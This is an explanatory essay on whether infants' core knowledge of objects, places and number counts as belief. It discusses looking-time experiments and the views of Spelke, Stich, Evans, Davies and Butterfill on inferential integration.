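# Core knowledge and belief: when does a mental representation count as something an agent believes?

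## What core knowledge is and why its status is disputed

Psychologists use the term "core knowledge" for a small set of principles and representations, about things such as objects, places and number, that appears in the first months of life and remains in use from then on. Each part belongs to a core system, which is an early-developing mental system that is specialised for one domain and runs automatically whenever a person attends to something in that domain. Many other animals seem to have the same systems. Some philosophers doubt that these states are knowledge, or even beliefs, because they seem to guide looking and certain kinds of action without being available for general reasoning. Core knowledge is an unusually well-studied test case for the general question, in the philosophy of mind, of what a creature must be able to do with a piece of information before it counts as believing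 it.

### The rotating screen

Much of the evidence comes from timing how long babies look at things. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, tested 24 infants with an average age of four and a half months. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a cardboard screen that lay flat on the floor. The screen rose like a drawbridge, turned through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, then swung back. In this stage, called habituation, the infants watched the screen until they were bored with it, which Baillargeon defined as looking at most half as long over three successive trials as they had over the first three.

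Then, for half of the infants, a yellow box with a clown's face stood behind the screen, in plain view until the rising screen hid it. These infants saw two events in alternation. In the possible event, the screen turned 112 degrees, to the point where it would meet the box, and went back. In the impossible event, it turned the full 180 degrees, through the space where the box had stood, and returned to reveal the box intact. An experimenter had lowered the box out of the way on a hidden platform and raised it again. Observers who could not see the display timed the infants' gaze. On average, these infants looked at the impossible event for 29.2 seconds and the possible one for 17.7 seconds. The other twelve infants saw the same two screen movements with no box, and looked at the full turn for an average of 15.1 seconds and the shorter one for 16.2 seconds.

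The habituation stage matters because the infants had already grown tired of the full turn by the end of it. If they cared only about new movement, they should have looked longer at the shorter turn. They did so only when there was no box, and the difference was trivial.

This is a violation-of-expectation experiment, which infers what infants expect from their looking longer at events that break the expectation. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) had introduced the screen version two years earlier, with slightly older babies, in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*. They were challenging the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that infants first grasp that objects still exist when out of sight at about nine months, when they begin to search for hidden toys. The new results suggested that he was wrong by several months, and perhaps wrong about the mechanism too.

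The effect is less clear at younger ages. Among 40 infants aged three and a half to four months, Baillargeon found no overall difference. She then divided them by how fast they had habituated. In the group who saw the box, the nine fast habituators looked longer at the impossible event (23.8 seconds against 14.7), while the slow ones did not. She made this split after looking at the data, which is reason for some suspicion, but the same pattern appeared in a new sample of 24 infants, with a Mr Potato Head in place of the box. In the main experiment, with the box and no-box groups combined, only infants who saw the full turn first looked longer at it. Baillargeon regarded such order effects as common in infant research and of little theoretical interest.

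Others explain the looking times without appealing to hidden objects. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, habituated 36 infants to one of three screen events and then showed them all three, along with a fourth. They concluded that preferences for the novel and the familiar determined the looking times. Infants often prefer to keep looking at something they have not finished taking in, and the impossible event repeats a familiar movement. A preference for the familiar movement alone cannot fully explain Baillargeon's results, since her no-box group had the same chance to show it and did not. The account works only if the box changes how infants respond to the movement, which is possible but needs further argument.

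Results also differ between measures. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured pupil size instead of looking time and found signs of an expectation about hidden objects at 18 months but none at 10. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the question of what makes infants look longer as "hotly debated". Still, the evidence for early object representation comes from more than one experiment. Newly hatched chicks, whose experience experimenters can control from the start, also represent objects that have gone out of sight, and studies that measure reaching have supported the looking results in human infants. Infants a few months old probably do represent hidden objects in some form.

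Even if the infants did represent the hidden box, it is unclear whether they believed it was there. Baillargeon wrote that they "understood" that the box was still there and that the screen could not pass through it, but "understood" could describe different abilities. The infants may believe that solid things do not pass through one another and reason from this to what the screen will do. Or a specialised mechanism may track the box and the screen and draw the infants' attention when their positions conflict, without giving them information they can use for any other purpose. Both would produce the same looking times. Infants of this age also leave a toy lying under a cloth that they are able to lift. Piaget thought that for them the toy had ceased to exist, while Baillargeon suspected that they cannot yet combine an action on the cloth with an action on the toy. Another possibility is that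 the representation that makes them look longer is not available to the processes that plan a grasp.

### Six systems between perception and belief

Elizabeth Spelke, the Harvard psychologist who helped to devise the screen experiment, has done most to turn such findings into a theory. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) describes at least six core systems, which represent objects, places, number, geometry, agents and social beings. Each applies to a wide range of things but represents only a few abstract properties of them. The object system represents bodies, whether cars or grapes, as holding together, moving on unbroken paths and being solid. The place system represents distances and directions. The number system represents rough quantities, and newborns can match 4 or 12 visible objects to a sequence of the same number of syllables, but fail when the choice is between 4 and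 8. The geometry system, which is the least studied, represents the forms of things, especially living things such as plants. Three-month-old infants expect agents to take efficient routes to their goals. Spelke proposes the social system as a hypothesis. It would represent beings who engage with one another and share experiences, and the evidence for it includes the finding that four-month-olds look longer at characters who imitate others.

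The systems have surprising limits. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. When the researchers removed the screen, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. Other trials showed that the infants had noticed and remembered that the duck and shoe looked different, but they did not use this difference to work out how many objects there were.

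In *Science and Core Knowledge*, Carey and Spelke (1996) gave an influential list of the features that core systems share. They were replying to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who held that children build and replace theories as scientists do, from the beginning. Carey and Spelke argued that children start instead with core systems, which are "largely innate, encapsulated, and unchanging", evolved long before humans did, and operate on the output of innate perceptual processes. They agreed that core systems resemble theories in being conceptual and in providing a foundation for later knowledge, but described four differences.

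Scientists often need instruments and considerable prior theory to find the things they study, whereas a core system can pick out an object or an agent from its visible pattern of motion. Only humans make theories, but chicks and monkeys appear to have core systems. People can use a theory for any task it bears on, while infants' core knowledge guides only some of their responses. For example, some of the analysis that lets infants predict where a moving object will be once it is out of view does not help them reach for it. People also revise or abandon theories, whereas Carey and Spelke argued that core systems gain detail but are never abandoned.

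The last of these features, fixity, has been challenged. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, adults and children aged four to six watched events on a computer screen that violated such principles, for instance one solid object passing through another. After a small amount of this evidence, they could set the principles aside when predicting what would happen next on the screen. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) answers similar findings from other researchers by arguing that the core system stays fixed and that the changes occur in the malleable systems of perception and thought that deal with it. This reply is consistent with the data, but it makes fixity harder to test, because any change in what people say or predict can be attributed to the malleable systems. Testing fixity therefore requires measures that bypass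 explicit judgement, and Spelke points to some, such as limits on performance that are the same in adults as in infants.

Spelke puts core systems in a "middle ground between perception and belief". Like perception, they work from birth, automatically and without awareness. Like belief, they concern things that nobody can sense directly, such as the solidity of an object no one has touched or what a person is trying to do. But she argues that they are not a blend of the two, because perception and belief both change with experience and give rise to conscious states, while core knowledge does neither. In her view, people learn that they have core knowledge through experiments, never by introspection.

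This position is contested. In *Core Perception*, Bai, Hafri and colleagues (2025) argue that many core representations are simply perceptual, since the same ones appear in adult vision. *"Core perception" cannot ignore issues of conceptual content and functional role* objects that this leaves out what the representations are about and what role they play in the mind. That role matters most for deciding whether they count as beliefs.

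### Belief, knowledge and the word "core"

A belief is usually understood as a state of taking something to be so, which shows in what a person infers and does. Someone who believes that the bakery shuts at six will hurry at ten to six if she wants bread. If she sees a light inside at half past six, she will conclude that it is the cleaner's, and she will tell a neighbour not to bother going. The belief can guide all of these responses without being prepared for them, because it combines with whatever else she believes and wants.

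Knowledge requires more than belief. A person can believe something false but cannot know it. Most philosophers add that a lucky guess is not knowledge, because the person needs good grounds, or at least a reliable way of getting such things right.

Core knowledge can be false. Carey and Spelke attribute to infants the principle that objects act on one another only by contact, but a magnet can move a paper clip without touching it. They also say that adults who have learned classical and quantum mechanics retain the core picture of objects, although these theories contradict it. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in the *Glossary* to his book on the developing mind, concludes that core knowledge is not knowledge and that one can have core knowledge of things that are untrue. He reports that Carey recommends the term "core cognition" for this reason.

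The change of name deals with the problem of truth, but it leaves a more serious doubt about whether core knowledge counts as belief at all. False beliefs are still beliefs. For example, someone who thinks the Earth is flat doesn't know its shape but has a belief about it, which he can use in reasoning and planning. Butterfill reserves the term "knowledge proper" for states that can enter inference and guide purposive action in any domain. If core states cannot do this, they are not knowledge proper, even if they are true.

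Spelke (1994) used the word "knowledge" in a sense she took from Piaget, in which a creature knows something about its surroundings when it systematically draws on it to make inferences about what it cannot perceive. By that standard, she wrote, infants of three months know about physical objects, people, number and space. The standard rules out mere sensitivity to what is in view, but it doesn't require that the results of these inferences be available for more than one use. A mechanism that worked out the position of an unseen box and passed the result only to the muscles that move the eyes would meet it. Much of the disagreement about whether infants "know" arises because some people use the word in this sense, while others also require that the information be more widely available.

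### What gets in and what gets out

Informational encapsulation and inferential isolation are two features of core systems that are easy to confuse but important to distinguish. A process is informationally encapsulated when it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. Inferential isolation limits what a state can affect, so an isolated state does not combine with a person's beliefs in reasoning.

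Encapsulation entered the discussion largely through the philosopher Jerry Fodor and his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor argued that the mind has modules, specialised processors that work fast, automatically and without drawing on what the person believes. He thought of them as input systems, like vision, and contrasted them with the central processes that form beliefs, where anything a person knows may be relevant.

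Navigation supplies a clear case of encapsulation. Linda Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room, turned 18-month-old children around with their eyes closed until they had lost their bearings, and let them search. The children could have used a brightly coloured wall to identify the correct corner, but they ignored it and relied on the shape of the room alone, as rats had done in earlier experiments by Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel. They could see the wall, and children who had kept their bearings readily used landmarks of that kind. But the process that restores a lost sense of direction did not draw on the landmark. Spelke calls this process modular in Fodor's sense, in adults as well as children.

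The results of such a process need not be isolated, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows. In the figure, two lines of equal length lie one above the other. One ends in fins that open outwards, the other in fins that fold back like arrowheads, and the line with the outward fins looks longer. It still looks longer to a person who has measured both lines and knows they are equal, because the visual process that determines how long they look does not use the measurement.

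Yet how the lines look is highly available to thought. Someone who hasn't measured them will believe that they differ in length, and might bet on it. After measuring them, she can conclude that sight is a poor guide to length in such figures. A scene painter who wants a low doorway to seem taller can conclude that she should paint fins at the ends of its posts. How the lines look can serve as a premise in reasoning about any subject, for any purpose.

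The premise in these cases may well be a judgement about how the lines look, so that the visual state itself never enters the reasoning. That bears on whether a perception can ever be a belief, but it does not show that an encapsulated state must also be isolated. A person can still go from the visual state to a judgement with the same content, and nothing then confines that judgement to a particular use.

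The reverse combination is possible too. Almost anything a person believes can make him blush, provided that it bears on what others think of him, so the process behind blushing takes in information from all over the mind. The signal that it sends to the blood vessels of the face has one job, and no one has ever reasoned from it. (He may notice that his face is hot and reason from that, which is a different state.)

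So the encapsulation of core systems is not enough to show that core knowledge isn't belief. Encapsulation explains why experience with magnets does not rid adults of the contact principle, and why a system might keep delivering results that its owner knows to be false. This is some reason to doubt that core knowledge is belief, since beliefs ordinarily change when the evidence turns against them, and a state that no evidence could change would be a strange sort of belief. But whether a core representation can serve as a premise or guide a plan depends on which other processes can use it once the system has produced it, and settling that requires evidence about isolation.

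### Principles, steps and outputs

Encapsulation and limited access are treated together partly because Fodor attributed both to modules. He held that the rest of the mind has little access to the representations a module computes on the way to its result. He did not say the same of the result itself, which the rest of the mind can use. The term "core knowledge" covers the principles by which a system works, the steps it goes through, and the outputs it delivers to the rest of the mind. There is no reason to expect that either all three count as beliefs or none do.

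Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, in a model Spelke favours, compare the core object system to a physics engine, the program that makes things fall and collide in a video game. The engine starts from a description of a scene, including each object's size, rough shape, mass, position and motion, and computes where everything will be a moment later. It then repeats the process from the new positions. In the rotating screen experiment, the engine would retain the position of the hidden box, advance the screen through its arc in small steps, and reach a point where the screen could go no further without occupying the same space as the box.

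An infant's core system may work according to the principle that solid objects do not pass through one another without containing any statement of it. Similarly, a pocket calculator gives the same answer for 3 + 5 as for 5 + 3 because of how its circuits work, though it contains no statement that the order of addition makes no difference. Butterfill's definition of core knowledge allows for this. A person has core knowledge of a principle if her core system represents the principle, or if the principle merely plays a special role in describing the system. In the latter case, the infant has no state with that content that could be a belief. On what Butterfill calls the Simple View, infants know or believe the principles and infer from them what particular objects will do. On the Core Knowledge View, a core system encodes the principles and generates the expectations, and neither the principles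 nor the expectations are things the infant knows.

On this model, the steps are real representations with definite contents, such as the position of the screen halfway through its arc. Nothing suggests that infants or adults can use these representations for anything outside the system that produces them. They resemble the comparisons between the two eyes' images that the visual system uses to compute depth. People see the depth and can think about it, but they have no access to the comparisons and could not use one as a reason for anything.

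Outputs are the most promising candidates for belief, but also the hardest to characterize. In the screen experiment, the output could be an expectation that the screen will stop, or only a pull on the infant's attention. Either could explain a long look. Research on navigation provides a little more evidence. Adults who lose their bearings in a rectangular room with no landmarks search only the corners that fit the room's shape. Information from the core place system affected their decision about where to go, and it served an aim that wasn't specific to that system, which was to find whatever the experimenter had hidden. This looks like the beginning of a role in practical reasoning, which is working out what to do from what one believes and wants. But many of the adults said afterwards that they had simply guessed, and could not say what had guided their search. Finding one's way is also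 what the place system is for, so the result leaves open whether they could have used the same information for anything else.

An adult might therefore believe a core system's outputs without believing the principles behind them, and an infant might believe neither. The answer may also differ for objects, places and number. Which of these states, if any, are beliefs depends on how widely available to inference and action a state must be to count as a belief.

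## The view that belief must be open to any inference and any purpose

On one demanding view, a state is a belief only if the person who has it can use it to reason about any subject and pursue any aim. Stephen Stich gave the best-known account of the requirement about reasoning. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), he distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He thought that people easily recognise the difference when they see examples. Psychologists had mostly ignored it, and Stich wanted to find out what the difference is based on before anyone decided that it didn't matter.

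Philosophers who study knowledge had long assumed some boundary of this kind. People infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs, but this can't go back forever, so some beliefs must arise without inference. When a pig comes into view, for example, a person may simply come to believe that a pig is nearby. Philosophers mostly left it to psychologists to find out what in her mind produces the belief.

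### Grammar, depth and pupils

Suppose that someone who has never studied grammar learns from a few samples how to apply the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". He can then classify new sentences quite consistently, and he believes his own verdicts, but he can't say how he reaches them. The mechanism behind them presumably uses stored information about the grammar of his language. Stich thought it obvious that the speaker does not believe this information, even though it helps to cause what he does believe. (He doubted that speakers really store rules of grammar one by one, and assumed it to keep the example simple.)

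Depth perception provides another example. Bela Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random black and white dots and showed one copy to each eye. Identical copies looked flat. When he shifted a section sideways in one copy, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he moved it towards the nose or the ears. Viewers believed that some dots looked nearer than others. To produce that belief, the visual system must register the size of the shift between the two images, but viewers could report only the apparent depth.

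Stich took his last example from Eckhard Hess, who showed men two nearly identical photographs of a young woman. A retoucher had enlarged her pupils in one of them. Something in the men had registered the size of her pupils, since they regularly found her more attractive in that photograph, but they could not say why, and most could not point to any difference between the two.

### Conscious access and inferential promiscuity

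Stich named two features that beliefs have and these states lack. One is conscious access. An adult who is asked about something she believes will normally say that it is so or, if she prefers to keep quiet, be aware of what she could have said. To allow for the repressed beliefs that psychoanalysts describe, Stich added the condition that no mechanism is blocking access. He observed that writing a grammar would be much less work if speakers could report its rules. They cannot, and no such mechanism explains why.

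The pupils are a harder case, because a man might notice the difference if someone asked him to compare them. Stich contrasted this with asking a woman for her mother's maiden name, which brings to mind a belief she has had all along. He suggested that asking about the pupils prompts the man to form a new belief, perhaps with the help of the state that had already registered their size. To explain why that earlier state wasn't a belief, Stich needed his other feature, inferential integration.

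He wrote that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous". Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead a person to almost any other. The claim is about which inferences she can make, and she need not make them all. Nobody draws every conclusion that follows from what they believe, and people also draw many that don't follow.

Stich's best illustration is a linguist who believes that if a certain rule belongs to the grammar of her language, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Suppose the rule does belong to the grammar, and her language system stores it and uses it whenever she listens to someone speak. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If she came to believe the rule, perhaps after reading a colleague's paper, she probably would. The stored state and the belief have the same content, but only the belief can combine with her other beliefs to yield a conclusion.

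Similarly, a man in Hess's study might believe only that the woman's earlobes are larger in one photograph, even though his visual system has registered her larger pupils. He won't conclude that several of her features are larger, as he might if he also believed that her pupils were.

In Stich's account, the state that registers a difference between the two eyes' images is isolated in both directions. It can lead directly only to beliefs about how things look, and probably no belief can produce it. A person could, however, acquire the corresponding belief, that the images differ by a certain amount, from a trustworthy friend or an instrument. The limit on what can produce the state is close to informational encapsulation, so the limit on what a state can lead to matters more for core knowledge.

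Stich's examples resemble the principles and intermediate steps of core systems more than their outputs, but the visual process he described ends in an ordinary belief about which dots look nearer. His examples therefore do not settle whether a baby's expectation about a hidden box is a belief or only a cause of later beliefs. Conscious access does not settle it either, because Stich described it in terms of what normal adults can report. Some philosophers, including Declan Smithies, give consciousness priority in defining belief, but integration is easier to test in a creature that cannot talk.

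### How promiscuous must a belief be?

Ordinary beliefs do not always combine as freely as Stich's description suggests. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that it is too strict to require a state to be integrated with all of a person's other beliefs, rather than only with enough of them, to count as a belief. For example, a person who can spell "deny" as soon as she is asked to may well fail to think of it when asked whether any four-letter English word ends in "eny".

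The looser version counts as beliefs some states that people cannot put into words. In one of Marley-Payne's examples, a driver named Ben has heard that his usual bridge is closed and will tell anyone who asks, but he still sets off towards it out of habit. He also takes his dry cleaning, because the old route goes past the cleaner's. The state that guides his driving conflicts with what he says, but it combines with his other aims. Marley-Payne agrees with Stich about stored grammar but denies that all unspoken states are like it.

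The spelling example is a weaker objection to Stich than it first appears. A hint lets the person use what she knows about "deny", whereas no hint will let a speaker reason from a rule that only her language system stores. Marley-Payne objects that a definition based on what is possible in principle makes belief depend on how the mind is built. If the mind consists entirely of modules, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued, there might be no beliefs at all. But an experimenter doesn't need to know how the mind is built to find out whether hints and extra time help someone use a piece of information.

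*La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (Skidelsky 2007) sets out Mark Richard's 1994 arguments against the contrast, including one that starts from the visual state. That state leads to the belief that some dots look nearer, and the belief can lead to almost any conclusion. If the two stages together count as one pattern of inference, the visual state is promiscuous too. It seems reasonable to reply that the later inferences depend only on the belief, since anyone who acquired it in another way could draw the same conclusions. The same reply applies to core systems. If one of them causes a belief, the belief may be widely available even though the core representation is not.

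Richard also pointed out that two beliefs can fail to combine because they represent the same thing differently. Someone who doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens may believe that Clemens is asleep, and that there will be trouble if Twain is asleep, without expecting trouble. Perhaps subdoxastic states fail to combine with beliefs for a similar reason. If so, the failure doesn't show that they aren't beliefs. But the person in the example can draw the inference once she learns that Twain was Clemens, whereas a speaker can't learn anything comparable that would bring her stored grammar into her reasoning. If she learned one of its rules, she would be reasoning from a new belief.

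### Harman's denial of the distinction

The philosopher Gilbert Harman had reached a conclusion in his 1973 book *Thought* that would abolish Stich's boundary. People judge distance from cues such as the overlap and texture of surfaces. Harman thought it natural to call this inference, since the cues make the judgement reasonable, and he traced the inference back to the stimulation of the retina. If inference takes place only between beliefs, the stimulations of the retina must be beliefs too.

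Stich accepted that perception might involve inference from the retina onwards. He thought scientists would have to settle this by finding out whether perceptual processes really resemble ordinary reasoning, not by asking whether the word "inference" sounds natural. But he denied that only beliefs can take part in inference. If psychologists find inference deep in the visual system, they will have found that other states can take part in it too.

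This looks like a disagreement about words, since Harman could keep the principle and use "belief" more widely. Stich replied that using the word more widely would not remove the difference between the states. Anyone who did so would need a new word for the states that people can report and use in every kind of reasoning.

Stich also pressed Harman to say what the perceiver believes when light strikes her retina. The belief can't be that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about their retinas. Harman answered that the stimulations represent something that may be impossible to put into words. Stich argued that the difficulty would remain even if the content were easy to state, because the perceiver could neither report it nor use it in further reasoning. For the same reason, he thought, we can say without difficulty what a subdoxastic state represents,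 as long as we don't claim that the person believes it.

Harman's principle would also make it easy to decide whether core knowledge counts as belief. In 1994, Spelke credited infants with knowledge on the grounds that they systematically infer things they cannot perceive. If only beliefs can take part in inference, these infants must have beliefs. But if Stich is right, a core system could infer where a hidden object is without the infant believing either the premises or the conclusion.

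### A rat, a poison and a change of desire

Gareth Evans approached belief through action. In *Reply*, Evans (1981) used the example of a rat that became ill after eating a poisonous food and now avoids it. Wright (1986) develops the example in detail in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. Evans thought it was a mistake to say, as people casually might, that the rat believes the food is poisonous. Comparing the rat with a person who does have that belief shows why.

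Suppose a woman believes the powder in a jar is poisonous. What she does with the powder depends on what she wants. If she wants to stay well, she will leave it alone. If she wants to protect her family, she will lock it away, and if she hates them, she may leave it where they will find it. If she wants an excuse to miss an appointment, she may take just enough to make herself ill. Her other beliefs matter too. If she thinks small daily doses would make her immune, and that immunity might one day be useful, she may start taking them. Evans described such a belief as being at the service of indefinitely many projects.

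The same exercise fails with the rat. The only relevant desire anyone would credit it with is to avoid distress, and its supposed belief is expressed only in avoidance. Calling this a belief adds nothing to the facts that the food made it ill and that it now stays away. Wright would begin to take talk of the rat's beliefs seriously if it moved some of the food to a place where an aggressor usually fed, kept its young from eating any and slipped some into an experimenter's tea.

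The rat's behaviour could be narrow because the state is usable only for avoidance, or because the rat has flexible information about the food but too few desires for the flexibility to show. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to find another aim the rat has, to which the information is relevant, and see whether the rat then uses it. Evans's account explains why a second aim is so important. Wright reports him as holding that beliefs exist only as parts of a system of interacting beliefs and desires, so a creature in which nothing interacts would have no beliefs at all.

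Evans was mainly interested in language. People understand sentences they have never heard before, and some philosophers explained this by supposing that speakers implicitly know a set of axioms that state, for example, what each name refers to. Someone who knows what a whole sentence means can use this knowledge for many purposes, including lying, but the supposed knowledge of an axiom can be used only to form beliefs about what sentences mean. Wright cannot think of a desire that would lead a speaker to use an axiom for anything else. He thinks the case for belief is weaker here than it is for the rat, because one can at least imagine what a more resourceful rat would do.

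Evans thought the axioms could still describe something real. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. A speaker might have a hundred states, one for each sentence, or twenty, one for each word, with two of them together explaining how she understands any given sentence. If she has twenty, she should be able to understand a new sentence made from familiar words, and an injury that leaves her unable to understand one sentence should tend to affect others that share a word with it. Evans called such states tacit knowledge and treated them as dispositions with underlying causes.

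Tacit knowledge in this sense is a good model for one reading of core principles. There can be evidence that a baby's object system is organised around solidity, just as there can be for a speaker's competence being organised around words, but neither would be evidence of belief. Waights Hickman disputes this conclusion about language in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, arguing that speakers do have rationally accessible knowledge of semantic principles and that their competence depends on it.

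### The plot of *Bleak House*

John Campbell objected in 1982 that some of what people undoubtedly know serves very few practical purposes. His example was the plot of Charles Dickens's novel *Bleak House*. If a belief must be useful for indefinitely many purposes, someone who has read the novel seems to have no beliefs about its plot.

Wright replies that what matters is whether the behaviour the knowledge explains would change if the person's desires and other beliefs changed, not what Campbell counted. A reader who wants to pass an examination will describe the plot correctly. If she wants to mislead a rival, she may describe it wrongly, and if a friend is halfway through the book, she may refuse to discuss it. Wright's own examples of ways to express explicit knowledge include lying, assent, silence and sarcastic denial.

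This seems right, and it makes Evans's test more precise. A belief about a dull subject may seldom be useful, but it can still guide any action it bears on. The rat's state is different because, as Evans described it, changing the rat's aims would never reveal a new use for it. But most of the variety on Wright's list comes from talking, so the reply helps less with creatures that cannot talk. For them, evidence of flexibility must come from different kinds of action.

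### Concepts as a further requirement

Evans connected the flexibility of belief with the way thoughts are put together. In his 1982 book *The Varieties of Reference* he proposed a generality constraint. Someone who can think that one thing has a certain property must be able to think the same thing to have any other property she has a conception of. If she can think that the kettle is hot and that the suitcase is heavy, she must also be able to think that the kettle is heavy. On this account, the thought that the kettle is hot draws on two abilities, one for thinking about the kettle and one for thinking about heat, and each can be used in other thoughts.

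To use a belief for varied purposes, a person has to be sensitive to what follows from it and what it follows from. These inferences connect the belief to other thoughts that share its parts, so the person must be able to think some of those thoughts too. How general that ability must be is disputed. *The generality of particular thought* criticises two arguments for a strong version of this requirement and defends a weaker one.

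Martin Davies used the constraint in 1989 to add a third criterion to Stich's two. As Skidelsky explains, Davies held that a belief has conceptualised content, which means that a person can have the belief only if she has the concepts that make it up. For example, she cannot believe that water is odourless without the concepts of water and of being odourless. But her visual system can register a difference between two images even if she has no concept of such differences.

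Davies thought that this criterion explains the other two. He doubted that the ability to report a state could be fundamental, partly because there seem to be unconscious beliefs. He also noted that people reason in accordance with rules of logic that they cannot state. He argued that what matters is whether a person can have thoughts with the content in question, which requires having the relevant concepts. Shared concepts would also explain how beliefs can combine in inference.

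Davies argued that even if a specialised system satisfied the generality constraint within its own small domain, its states and the person's beliefs would not satisfy it together. For example, a woman can think that her cat is hungry while her visual system registers that a patch has a certain disparity between the eyes. She cannot think that the cat has that disparity, because she lacks the concept, and the early stages of her vision cannot represent that the patch is hungry, because they contain no information about hunger.

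Skidelsky agrees that there is an intuitive distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states, but argues that conceptualisation does not make it a principled one. Davies's reply is still useful for thinking about core systems, which Carey and Spelke describe as conceptual. The object system may be able to represent any object it tracks as being in any of a wide range of places. Its representations would then have some of the structure of thoughts, but by Davies's criterion they would not be beliefs unless the infant could also combine the same concepts with whatever else she can think about.

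### Butterfill's definition of knowledge

Butterfill (2020) applies this tradition to infants in *The Developing Mind*. He defines knowledge proper as something that is available for inference and action in any domain, and that a person can sometimes arrive at by inference. The book is mainly about how knowledge emerges in children, but he takes beliefs, desires and intentions to be integrated in the same way.

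In the book's *Introduction*, Butterfill imagines an infant who wants a toy and searches exactly where it was lost, as if she knew where it was. He would deny that she knows this if the state behind her search could guide only an arbitrarily limited range of actions. Because the definition rules out only arbitrary limits, it avoids Campbell's objection. Knowledge of a novel's plot has few uses because of what it is about and what people want. But information about where a toy is would help an infant get it, so if she could use that information only to direct her gaze, the limit would be harder to explain in this way.

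A sophisticated state can still fail the test. Butterfill describes coffee shop servers who lift mugs from the trays they are carrying. They keep the tray level by anticipating how its weight will change, and they may drop everything if someone else removes a mug while they are looking away. The motor representations behind this skill predict the effects of an action quite precisely, but Butterfill thinks it plausible that they are not integrated with what the server believes and wants. He takes the same view of the representations that perceptual processes use.

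Butterfill borrows the term "inferential integration" from Stich but defines it in two clauses. The first is that inference and practical reasoning can bring the states into approximately rational relations that are not accidental. The second is that this will characteristically happen when nothing prevents it. His examples of obstacles are time pressure, distraction, exhaustion, self-deception and motives for being irrational. Stich's definition concerned the number of routes between beliefs. Butterfill's second clause adds a tendency to use them, so conflicts between someone's beliefs should not persist without a reason.

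Butterfill has worded this clause in two ways. In the *Introduction*, he writes that rational harmony will characteristically "be maintained" among currently active states. In the handout for a later talk, *Inferential Isolation Is a Barrier to Understanding Cognitive Development* (2023), he writes that it will "characteristically emerge, eventually", and no longer restricts it to active states.

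Suppose a man believes that his sister is abroad until Friday but has also agreed to collect her from work on Wednesday, and for a week he never thinks of both at once. The earlier wording gives no reason to expect him to notice the conflict, because the two states have not been active together. Under the later wording, he should eventually resolve it, though he may take some time. The earlier wording therefore covers fewer states and allows less delay.

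The choice of wording affects what an experiment can show. Suppose that a baby looks longer when a hidden toy fails to reappear, but does not search for it a minute later. On the earlier wording, this counts against integration only if her representation of the toy was still active when she had the chance to search. On the later wording, a single failure proves little, since harmony might emerge with more time and Butterfill sets no deadline. Adults provide a better test of the later wording. If someone has believed for decades that magnets act at a distance, and her core system still generates expectations based on contact, the two have had plenty of time to come into agreement. But the later wording is also more likely to exclude ordinary beliefs, since people may go for years without connecting two things they believe.

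### The argument against the Simple View

Butterfill uses his definition to argue against the Simple View, which holds that infants know the principles of object perception and reason from them. He grants that the view is attractive because it is the simplest explanation of what infants can do, describes their abilities fairly accurately, and implies that development is just a matter of acquiring more knowledge.

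In his lecture notes *A Problem*, Butterfill mentions philosophers who reject views like the Simple View on more general grounds. José Luis Bermúdez holds that creatures without language cannot make inferences, and Donald Davidson that they cannot think at all. Butterfill declines to rely on these arguments, because science has overturned intuitions about matters as basic as space and time. His own objection is that the Simple View makes false predictions, because infants' abilities have limits that abilities based on knowledge would not have.

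1. If the Simple View is true, infants who look longer when a hidden object seems to vanish know or believe that the object is still there.
2. Knowledge and belief can guide any purposive action to which they are relevant, unless there is an obstacle.
3. In some situations infants have a purpose to which the object's location is relevant, but do not act on it.
4. No obstacle explains this failure.
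5. So the infants do not know or believe that the object is there, and the Simple View is false.

Premise 1 needs support from looking-time experiments that rule out simpler explanations. If a preference for familiar events explained why babies look at the rotating screen, there would be no expectation about the box to call knowledge. The Simple View would then lose its evidence even without Butterfill's argument.

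Premise 2 follows from the definition of knowledge, which Butterfill says he takes for granted, so no experiment on infants could establish it. A defender of the Simple View could reject that definition and use "knowledge" in Spelke's broader sense, just as Harman used "belief" more broadly than Stich. Stich's answer would then apply here too. If some states can guide any relevant action and others cannot, that difference remains whatever we call them. The more serious problem is that ordinary adult beliefs may fail the same test, as in Marley-Payne's spelling example. The premise therefore needs evidence that undoubted beliefs are much more widely available than the states in question.

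For premise 3, experimenters have to test the same information in different tasks, preferably at the same age. Butterfill cites a gap of around five months between when infants look as though they expect hidden objects to persist and when they reach for them. He also cites an apparent gap in the other direction: infants will reach for an object in the dark, but five-month-olds did not look longer when an object hidden by darkness failed to reappear. He admits that the results of this experiment are complicated. If they hold up, the difficulty of reaching cannot fully explain the gaps, because here infants succeed at the reaching task but not the looking task.

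The claim that there was no obstacle is the hardest to support, since one can always suggest another obstacle. Researchers need to show that infants want the object and can carry out the action. A good control is to repeat the task with a transparent screen instead of an opaque one. If infants pull the transparent screen aside to get a toy, neither weakness nor lack of interest explains why they leave the opaque one alone. This control does not rule out a memory that is strong enough to hold a baby's gaze but too weak to start a search. Butterfill also points to similar gaps between looking and searching in some adult apes and monkeys, which suggests that immaturity isn't the cause. But chicks a few days old search successfully for hidden objects, as do many other animals, so early object representation does not always come with this gap.

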